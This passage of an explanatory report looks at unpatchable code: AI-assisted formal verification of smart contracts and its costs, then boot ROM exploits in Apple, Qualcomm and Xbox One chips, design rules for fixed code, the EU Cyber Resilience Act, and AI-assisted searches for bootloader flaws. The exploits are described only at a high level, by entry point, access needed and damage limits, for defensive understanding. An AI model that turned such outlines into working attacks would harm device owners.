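|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morpho Blue | Lending | 503 | 84,090 | 14 hours | 1 | Yes |
| Safe | Wallet | 657 | 58,986 | 18 hours | 2 | No |
| Comet | Lending | 891 | 155,651 | 26 hours | 6 | Yes |
| Uniswap v3 pool | Exchange | 1,611 | 162,053 | 30 hours | 1 | Yes |
| MetaMorpho | Vault | 1,305 | 199,933 | 35 hours | 5 | No |

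LLMs are improving rapidly at verification. In August 2025, *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* found that models did well on small proofs but worse as proofs grew.

The last column matters for unpatchable code because only five of the nine proofs cover bytecode that runs on Ethereum, apart from details such as values set at deployment. The MetaMorpho proof covers a copy that the researchers compiled with a newer version of Solidity, because the original compiler had the bug with stored lists.

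These proofs also don't show that a contract's design is sound. For Solidity contracts, a program drafts the specification by translating the source code, so the specification inherits any mistake in the developer's logic. Such a proof for Balancer's pools would have succeeded even though the pools rounded in the wrong direction. To rule out this kind of mistake, somebody must also prove a property such as the swap-and-return rule, which EquiVM can then extend to the bytecode. The framework also leaves out calls that run out of gas, the computing budget that the caller pays for. A withdrawal function that always ran out of gas would pass verification, even though it would lock up every deposit.

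### Choosing what to prove

AI agents are reducing the work of proving statements, but somebody still has to choose the statement to prove. A mathematical conjecture usually comes with an exact statement, but no such statement exists for the safety of a new contract. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) cautions that success in mathematics may not carry over to software, where a proof has to deal with running code, explicit specifications and subtle side conditions.

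AI models can help write specifications, with mixed results. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), three models wrote annotated code for 303 functions in ordinary software, and the VeriFast verifier accepted 31.4% of the results. The acceptance rate was 24.6% when the models started from a plain-language description and 39.9% when they had the most complete formal description. At least one of the models, Gemini 2.5, is now well out of date, so current models would probably score higher.

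Passing the verifier is a weak test because the specification may guarantee nothing useful. *VerusEval* (2026) includes a check for such specifications. For the vault, a model might specify that every entry is at least zero after a withdrawal, which is true and easy to prove but would not stop a theft.

The EquiVM agents did better because they could compare each specification with its bytecode. They ran both on thousands of random inputs and corrected the differences, most of which concerned the order of a contract's checks. This took one to five hours per contract. No comparable test can show whether a contract does what its depositors expect.

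Buterin argues that no proof can establish correctness in the ordinary sense, because nobody can put human intentions into a computer. He suggests expressing the intention in several independent ways, for example by asking ten friends to list the properties a program should have, and then checking that every version agrees with the code. If somebody had listed the swap-and-return rule for Balancer's pools in 2022, an attempt to prove it for the full calculations should have failed and exposed the error.

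### What a proof costs compared with a search

Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou ran their whole evaluation within a month on two $200 subscriptions. That is about $44 for each of the nine large contracts, though the flat rate may not reflect the real cost of the computing. GPT-5's search for new flaws in 2025 cost $1.22 per contract. The owner of frozen code pays for a proof once, while an attacker may search again with every new model.

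A rough calculation shows when a proof is worth its cost. Gervais and Zhou assumed that one contract in 1,000 has an exploitable flaw. If thieves eventually find every flaw in unpatchable code and take everything, the average loss is a thousandth of the money in the contract. A proof that cost $44 in computing and removed all such flaws would pay for itself once a contract held $44,000. If experts also charged $10,000, an invented figure, to choose the properties and check the specification, the contract would have to hold about $10 million. Expert fees would therefore matter far more than computing costs. Developers who first search their code with AI agents would remove some flaws cheaply, so a contract would need to hold even more money to justify a proof.

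Contracts that change need repeated proof work. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou measured this on Safe, where an agent repaired the proof in under two hours after each small change to the source. Repairing it after a switch to a different way of compiling the same source took 11 hours and 14 prompts. Some of the work on other contracts also took longer because AI companies' anti-hacking filters repeatedly interrupted the agents, even though the work was defensive.

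### Will AI find every flaw, or will developers need proofs?

Some experts expect bug searches alone to become very thorough. Buterin quotes Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, as saying that software has a limited number of defects and that developers can now find them all. He agrees that defenders will come out ahead, and he sees formal verification as one of several methods that will make this happen.

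Auditors are more doubtful. Sui's *AI Is Reshaping the Smart Contract Security Arms Race* reports on a panel of four who discussed whether AI would find all the bugs within a year, and all said no. Seth Hallem of Certora expects new kinds of attack. Ben Samuels of Trail of Bits pointed out that a model can only find flaws in code that someone shows it. Cosmin Radoi, whose company Asymptotic specializes in verification, thinks proofs are the more likely way to eliminate whole classes of bug. Robert Chen of OtterSec noted that some of the largest thefts no longer involve faulty code.

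One of Hallem's examples allows a rough estimate of how many bugs a careful search misses. A Certora researcher found seven critical bugs in a client's code, and an AI model also found seven, but only three were the same, so together they found 11. If the two searches were independent, the expected total is 7 × 7 ÷ 3, or about 16, so both missed about five. One case with such small numbers proves little, and the real total would be higher if some bugs are hard for everyone to find.

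Other auditors have questioned whether formal verification adds much to a search for bugs. *Why fuzzing over formal verification?* (Trail of Bits, 2024) reports that the firm's fuzzer, running on a laptop, found within minutes two well-known bugs that formal verification had found in the MakerDAO and Compound contracts. The firm also had trouble finding public examples of bugs that only formal verification had caught. But Trail of Bits already knew which two bugs its fuzzer was looking for, and proofs are mainly useful for showing that no bug of a certain kind remains, which a fuzzer can't do. After the Balancer theft, the firm recommended using both, with fuzzers concentrating on whatever the proof simplifies.

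Trying to prove code correct can also be a good way to find bugs. According to Category Labs' *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026), AI models often missed bugs in an ordinary review but found them when asked to prove the same code correct. A proof has to cover every case, including those a reviewer might skip because they look harmless.

zkSecurity considers a three-year-old audit almost worthless in most cases, even if the code hasn't changed. A proof of frozen code ages much better, but the firm says somebody should attack the proof as well, by looking for missing properties, false assumptions and differences between the verified code and the deployed code. That review matters most for unpatchable contracts, because developers can strengthen a specification after release but can't act on what the stronger one reveals.

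Buterin thinks verification works best when the goal is much simpler than the code. A vault fits that description well because a few rules cover most of what its depositors care about. Proving those rules and carefully reviewing the specification could reasonably replace the option of patching flaws in the code itself. An exchange like Balancer fits less well, since the prover couldn't handle its calculations and its developers didn't think of the rule that mattered.

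Radoi no longer plans to publish specifications, because AI agents reason well about them and attackers could use them to find the parts of the code with the weakest guarantees. Buterin emphasizes that users can check a short list of proved statements instead of all the code, but they can't do this if the list is secret. Depositors in a contract with no administrator must then trust its developers again, as they would if somebody held an upgrade key.

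## How do makers of boot ROMs and other fixed hardware cope?

Chip makers were shipping code that nobody could change long before smart contracts existed. Unlike contract developers, they face attackers who can take a chip home, open the case and tamper with it. But an attacker usually has to get hold of each device separately, and the maker can fix a flaw in the next model.

### The chain of trust

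When an iPhone starts, each program checks Apple's digital signature on the next, an arrangement called a chain of trust. According to Apple, the boot ROM loads a larger program, iBoot, which loads the kernel, the core of the operating system.

To sign a program, Apple computes a fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program, and locks the fingerprint with a private key. The boot ROM holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. When the phone starts, it computes the fingerprint of the program in its storage and compares it with the signed one.

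An update can replace iBoot or the kernel because the stage before each accepts any new version with a valid signature. The boot ROM has no stage before it, and an attacker who exploits a flaw there can switch off every later check.

The boot ROM also has to let owners repair phones whose stored software is damaged. If it can't load the next stage, it enters a recovery mode, in which the owner connects the phone to a computer by cable and restores the software. The fixed code must therefore accept data from outside, and the code that handles this data is a likely place for flaws. A recovery mode was the entry point for checkm8, for the 2026 exploit of Apple's A12 and A13 chips, and for a recent exploit of Qualcomm's boot ROM.

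### usbliter8 and the Secure Enclave

Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, its exploit for Apple's A12 and A13 chips, on June 18, 2026, after reporting the flaw to Apple. According to The Hacker News (2026), it also works on two Apple Watch chips, and the affected products include the iPhone XS and 11, several iPads and the HomePod mini. An attacker must have the device in hand and connect it by cable to a small circuit board, but can then run any program before Apple's signature checks begin.

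The flaw combines a fault in the chip's USB controller, which Synopsys designed, with a protective setting that the boot ROM left open. Apple's USB software happened to compensate for the fault in the older A11, and the setting appears to be correct from the A14 onward. Reviewers who looked only at the boot ROM's code and assumed that the controller worked properly could easily have missed the problem.

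How much an attacker gains depends on the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that guards the keys to the user's data. Apple says the Secure Enclave passes those keys to dedicated encryption hardware without exposing them to the main processor. Taking over the main processor therefore doesn't give an attacker the keys. The Secure Enclave also limits access to user data in recovery mode. On the A12 and later chips, the boot ROM sets this limit before it enters the mode that usbliter8 uses, so the limit should already be in force when the attack starts. The older chips vulnerable to checkm8 don't set it at that stage.

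Apple confirmed that attackers cannot reach user data directly through the Usbliter8 exploit, according to Apostol's *Usbliter8 Exploit Targets Apple SecureROM in Older iPhones, iPhone XS–11*. But the researchers warned that it "opens up wider attack vectors to compromise the Secure Enclave", according to SecurityWeek's *New Exploit Bypasses Apple's Boot Defenses, Affects Millions of iPhones*. Apple now has to rely mainly on the Secure Enclave in these phones, because the boot ROM no longer provides a reliable second barrier.

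### Qualcomm's boot ROM

In April 2026 the security firm Kaspersky (2026) described a boot ROM flaw in seven series of Qualcomm chips used in phones, tablets, car parts and industrial equipment. The flaw is in a recovery mode meant for repairs. An attacker with a few minutes of physical access to a device can get past the chip's main protections and, in some cases, install hidden software that controls the whole device. On a phone, that could expose passwords, files, the camera and the microphone.

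checkm8's changes disappear when the phone restarts. On the Qualcomm chips, malicious software may fake a restart, and Kaspersky says that only a complete loss of power, such as a fully drained battery, guarantees a clean one. The firm also warns that someone could tamper with a device in a repair shop or before it reaches the buyer.

The Qualcomm chips have a second processor for the modem, with its own boot ROM. Designers assumed that nobody could read that ROM and that it would run only approved code. Kozlov and Anufrienko, in *Qualcomm BootROM*, report that both assumptions failed once they controlled the main processor. A separate processor is useful only if the main processor cannot undo its protections. Apple's design has held up better in this respect so far.

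### The Xbox One

Microsoft worried most about attacks by the console's owner. According to Chen's *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019), before the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4, people had modified every game console to play pirated games. Chen explains that Microsoft therefore treated everything outside the main chip as untrustworthy, including the console's own memory.

On the Xbox One, Microsoft could replace all the software above the boot ROM, and it changed the keys over time so that breaking one version didn't give access to the next. Only the boot ROM lay outside "that safety net", according to RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the summary of a conference talk by Markus Gaasedelen. The boot ROM had about 19 KB of executable code, less than the largest contract Ethereum allows. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* describes heavy review,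 strict separation of memory and random delays that made the chip's timing hard to predict.

Gaasedelen's talk presented the first known break of this boot ROM, about 12 years after the console's launch. He disturbed the chip's power supply during startup, so that the chip made errors and skipped protections. A proof that the code was correct would not have prevented the attack, because such proofs assume that the processor does what its instructions specify.

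The break works only on the original 2013 model. The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years* reports that by the end of 2014 Microsoft had switched on monitors that detect this kind of interference. Gaasedelen says he wants to help people repair and preserve aging consoles, for example by replacing disc drives that work only with their original circuit board. By 2026 the Xbox One's successor had been on sale for more than five years, so the boot ROM had protected the console for most of the time that piracy could have hurt its sales.

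| Case | Made public | What the attacker needs | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| checkm8 (Apple A5 to A11) | 2019 | The device and a cable | A restart removes changes; the Secure Enclave protects data |
| usbliter8 (Apple A12, A13, S4, S5) | June 2026 | The device, a cable and a small circuit board | The Secure Enclave protects data |
| Qualcomm, seven series | April 2026 | The device for a few minutes | A complete loss of power may remove changes |
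| Xbox One, 2013 model | 2026 | The opened console and electronic equipment | Later models detect the interference |

### Design rules for fixed code

The most widely shared rule is to keep fixed code small. Ozment and Schechter's study of OpenBSD found 8.6 reported flaws per million lines in the original code. At that rate, a boot ROM of 5,000 lines would contain about 0.04 flaws on average, and one of 100,000 lines about 0.9. These figures are probably too low for boot code, because the study counted only flaws that people had found, and because a boot ROM's recovery mode handles data that an attacker may control.

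Code that doesn't have to be in ROM belongs in a stage that the maker can update. OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips, has a ROM that does little more than check the signature on a second program in rewritable memory. A later stage may have to do much more. GRUB2, a program that commonly starts Linux, reads image files, fonts, network traffic and many kinds of file system, and Microsoft lists 11 flaws that its researchers found in it. The maintainers could fix them with an update, which would have been impossible if GRUB2 had been in ROM.

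The first stage doesn't always have to be fixed. The 2018 firmware resilience guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, allow makers to change it if they protect it well enough. Whoever controls the changes then becomes a target, as the holder of a smart contract's upgrade key does.

Some chips reserve a little space for corrections. The Nvidia chip in the Nintendo Switch has a small set of fuses, tiny elements that the factory can set once to override a few instructions in the boot ROM. After researchers published a flaw in that ROM in 2018, Nintendo used the fuses to correct new consoles. It could not correct those already sold, because the factory locks the fuses before shipping. Leaving them unlocked would have allowed later repairs, but it would also have given attackers a way to alter the chip's most trusted code.

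Makers also need to cancel signatures, because the old version of a fixed program still has a valid signature and an attacker could put it back. After the GRUB2 fixes, the maintainers raised the minimum version that the preceding boot stage will accept, and worked with manufacturers to update a list of forbidden programs. Microsoft warns that such updates can leave a computer unable to start if something goes wrong. In case a signing key is stolen, NXP's i.MX chips store fingerprints of four keys and let the maker cancel up to three by setting fuses.

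A maker can also test more, and prove more about its code, before manufacture, when corrections are still cheap. In 2018, engineers at Amazon Web Services and their academic partners proved that the initial boot code in the company's data centers never reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Their tools had to model the hardware that the code interacts with, and a reviewer of Apple's A12 would have needed such a model too. Semiconductor Engineering argues that makers should also test a chip's resistance to electrical interference instead of assuming it.

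### Equipment that stays in service for decades

Industrial equipment may run for decades, whereas people replace phones every few years. Kozlov and Anufrienko write that one affected Qualcomm chip is used in smart utilities, retail and security, logistics and networking. They advise owners to physically replace the chips. Such a chip usually sits inside a modem module on a circuit board, so in practice the owner has to replace the module or the whole device.

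Suppose owners replace a fifth of their phones each year but only a fifteenth of their industrial devices. Five years after corrected chips go on sale, 33% of the flawed phones would still be in use, compared with 71% of the flawed industrial devices. After ten years, the shares would be 11% and 50%.

Until they replace the equipment, owners can isolate it. Kaspersky recommends strict control over who can touch a device, from supply through maintenance to disposal. The Hacker News gives similar advice on Apple's chips: organizations should list the affected devices in sensitive roles, replace those first and never connect them to untrusted computers in recovery mode. Isolation works well in a locked control room but is much harder for a smart meter on an outside wall.

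Siemens's S7-1500 controllers, which run machinery in factories and utilities, had too little fixed code rather than a mistake in it. In January 2023 the security firm Red Balloon disclosed that more than 100 models lacked a fixed starting point for checking their software, so someone with physical access could replace that software without the controller detecting it. An update could not add the missing hardware, so Siemens told customers to restrict physical access to trusted staff and began selling corrected versions.

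Isolation suits these flaws because attackers need physical access to exploit any of them. It would help much less against a flaw they could reach over a network the equipment depends on.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers to plan for flaws over a product's whole life. It covers most hardware and software that connects to other devices or networks. Under the adopted text, makers must start reporting actively exploited flaws in September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. The main duties apply from December 2027.

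From then on, makers must not sell products with known exploitable flaws and must be able to fix flaws through security updates. They must support a product for at least five years, unless people are likely to use it for less time. The Act's preamble expects longer support for industrial control systems. Buyers must be able to see the month and year support ends, so a factory owner can plan replacements before updates stop.

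A boot ROM cannot satisfy the update rule by itself, but the rule applies only "where applicable" and depends on a risk assessment, so a small boot ROM in a product that the maker can otherwise update is probably acceptable. A serious boot ROM flaw would be harder to handle, because a maker who learns that a product does not comply must correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it, and an update could not correct the flaw. Regulators will have to decide when a flaw that needs physical access justifies a recall.

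Apart from the reporting duty, the Act mostly doesn't apply to products sold before December 2027, unless the maker substantially changes them later. Its main rules therefore won't cover most phones and modems that contain the flawed Apple and Qualcomm chips. The Act also excludes medical devices and cars, which have their own EU rules.

### Has AI found flaws in boot code?

The best-documented case is Microsoft's search for flaws in GRUB2 and two other bootloaders, U-Boot and Barebox, which are common in embedded systems. The researchers found 20 using Security Copilot, the company's AI assistant, along with automated testing, code analysis tools and manual review. The maintainers released fixes in February 2025.

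The researchers first used Copilot to identify which parts of GRUB2 were likely to contain flaws, and chose the code that reads file systems. They then asked it for the five most pressing problems in one file system's code. Three were false alarms, one was real but impossible to exploit, and the fifth was an exploitable integer overflow, the kind of flaw that emptied Truebit's contract. They also used Copilot to help find similar mistakes elsewhere in GRUB2 and to search for other projects with similar code, which led them to U-Boot and Barebox.

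Microsoft estimated that the assistant saved about a week of work, a modest gain, but the models of early 2025 were far weaker than those available now. The result also concerns updatable code, so it provides little direct evidence about boot ROMs, although a boot ROM's recovery mode can contain the same kinds of mistake.

There is no public evidence that AI found the flaws in Apple's or Qualcomm's boot ROMs. checkm8 dates from 2019, before language models could do such work. Kaspersky reported the Qualcomm flaw in March 2025. The flaw behind usbliter8 may be older than its publication suggests. In a complaint quoted by 9to5Mac, the Canadian company Magnet Forensics alleges that the exploit came from secret work one of its former engineers did between November 2023 and November 2024. Gaasedelen did use AI on the Xbox One, but according to The CyberSec Guru, he used it to build software imitations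 of the boot ROM on which he could test ideas.

Boot ROMs may be harder for AI to search than contracts, whose bytecode is public, because a boot ROM may be unreadable until somebody breaks into the chip. Once one person has extracted the code, anyone with a copy can search it. Judging by the prices for contracts, searching a program the size of the Xbox One's boot ROM might then cost only a few dollars. A search of the code may still miss a fault in the surrounding hardware, like the one in Apple's USB controller.

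### How a chip differs from a contract

| | Boot ROM flaw | Contract flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Who can attack | Someone holding the device | Anyone with an internet connection |
| What one attack reaches | One device | Up to all the money in the contract |
| How the attacker profits | Data on the device, or selling the tool | Takes the money directly |
| How fast the damage spreads | One device at a time | Often a single transaction |
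| What the owner can do | Guard or replace the device | Withdraw, if there is time |

Cheaper discovery therefore changes less for chips than for smart contracts, because an attacker must also reach each device. Suppose finding a boot ROM flaw costs $200,000 and reaching each device costs $50 in time and travel. An attacker with 1,000 targets pays $250 per device. If AI cuts the cost of discovery to $2,000, the attacker still pays $52 per device, about a fifth of the original cost. With a smart contract, discovery is nearly the whole cost, since carrying out the attack on Truebit cost less than $40.

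A company that sells tools for getting into devices can spread the cost of finding a flaw over many customers. Magnet Forensics and Paradigm Shift both develop such tools and sell them to governments, including police forces, according to The Star's *iPhone hacking firm sues ex-worker over alleged theft of secrets* (2026). A flaw that no update can remove is especially valuable to them because it can be exploited for as long as people use the devices. If Magnet's allegations are true, at least one company knew of the flaw at issue about 19 months before it became public, and phone owners could not have known during that time that they needed to guard their devices.

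In July 2026 a judge ordered the usbliter8 material taken offline, according to Chawake's *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline* (2026). By then the code had been public for about a month, and the order cannot delete copies people had already made.

Attackers need physical access because of how boot ROMs are designed. If a boot ROM accepted software over a network, one attacker might reach every device of that model at once, much as a thief can reach every copy of a flawed contract. This is a strong reason to leave network code to a later stage that the maker can update.
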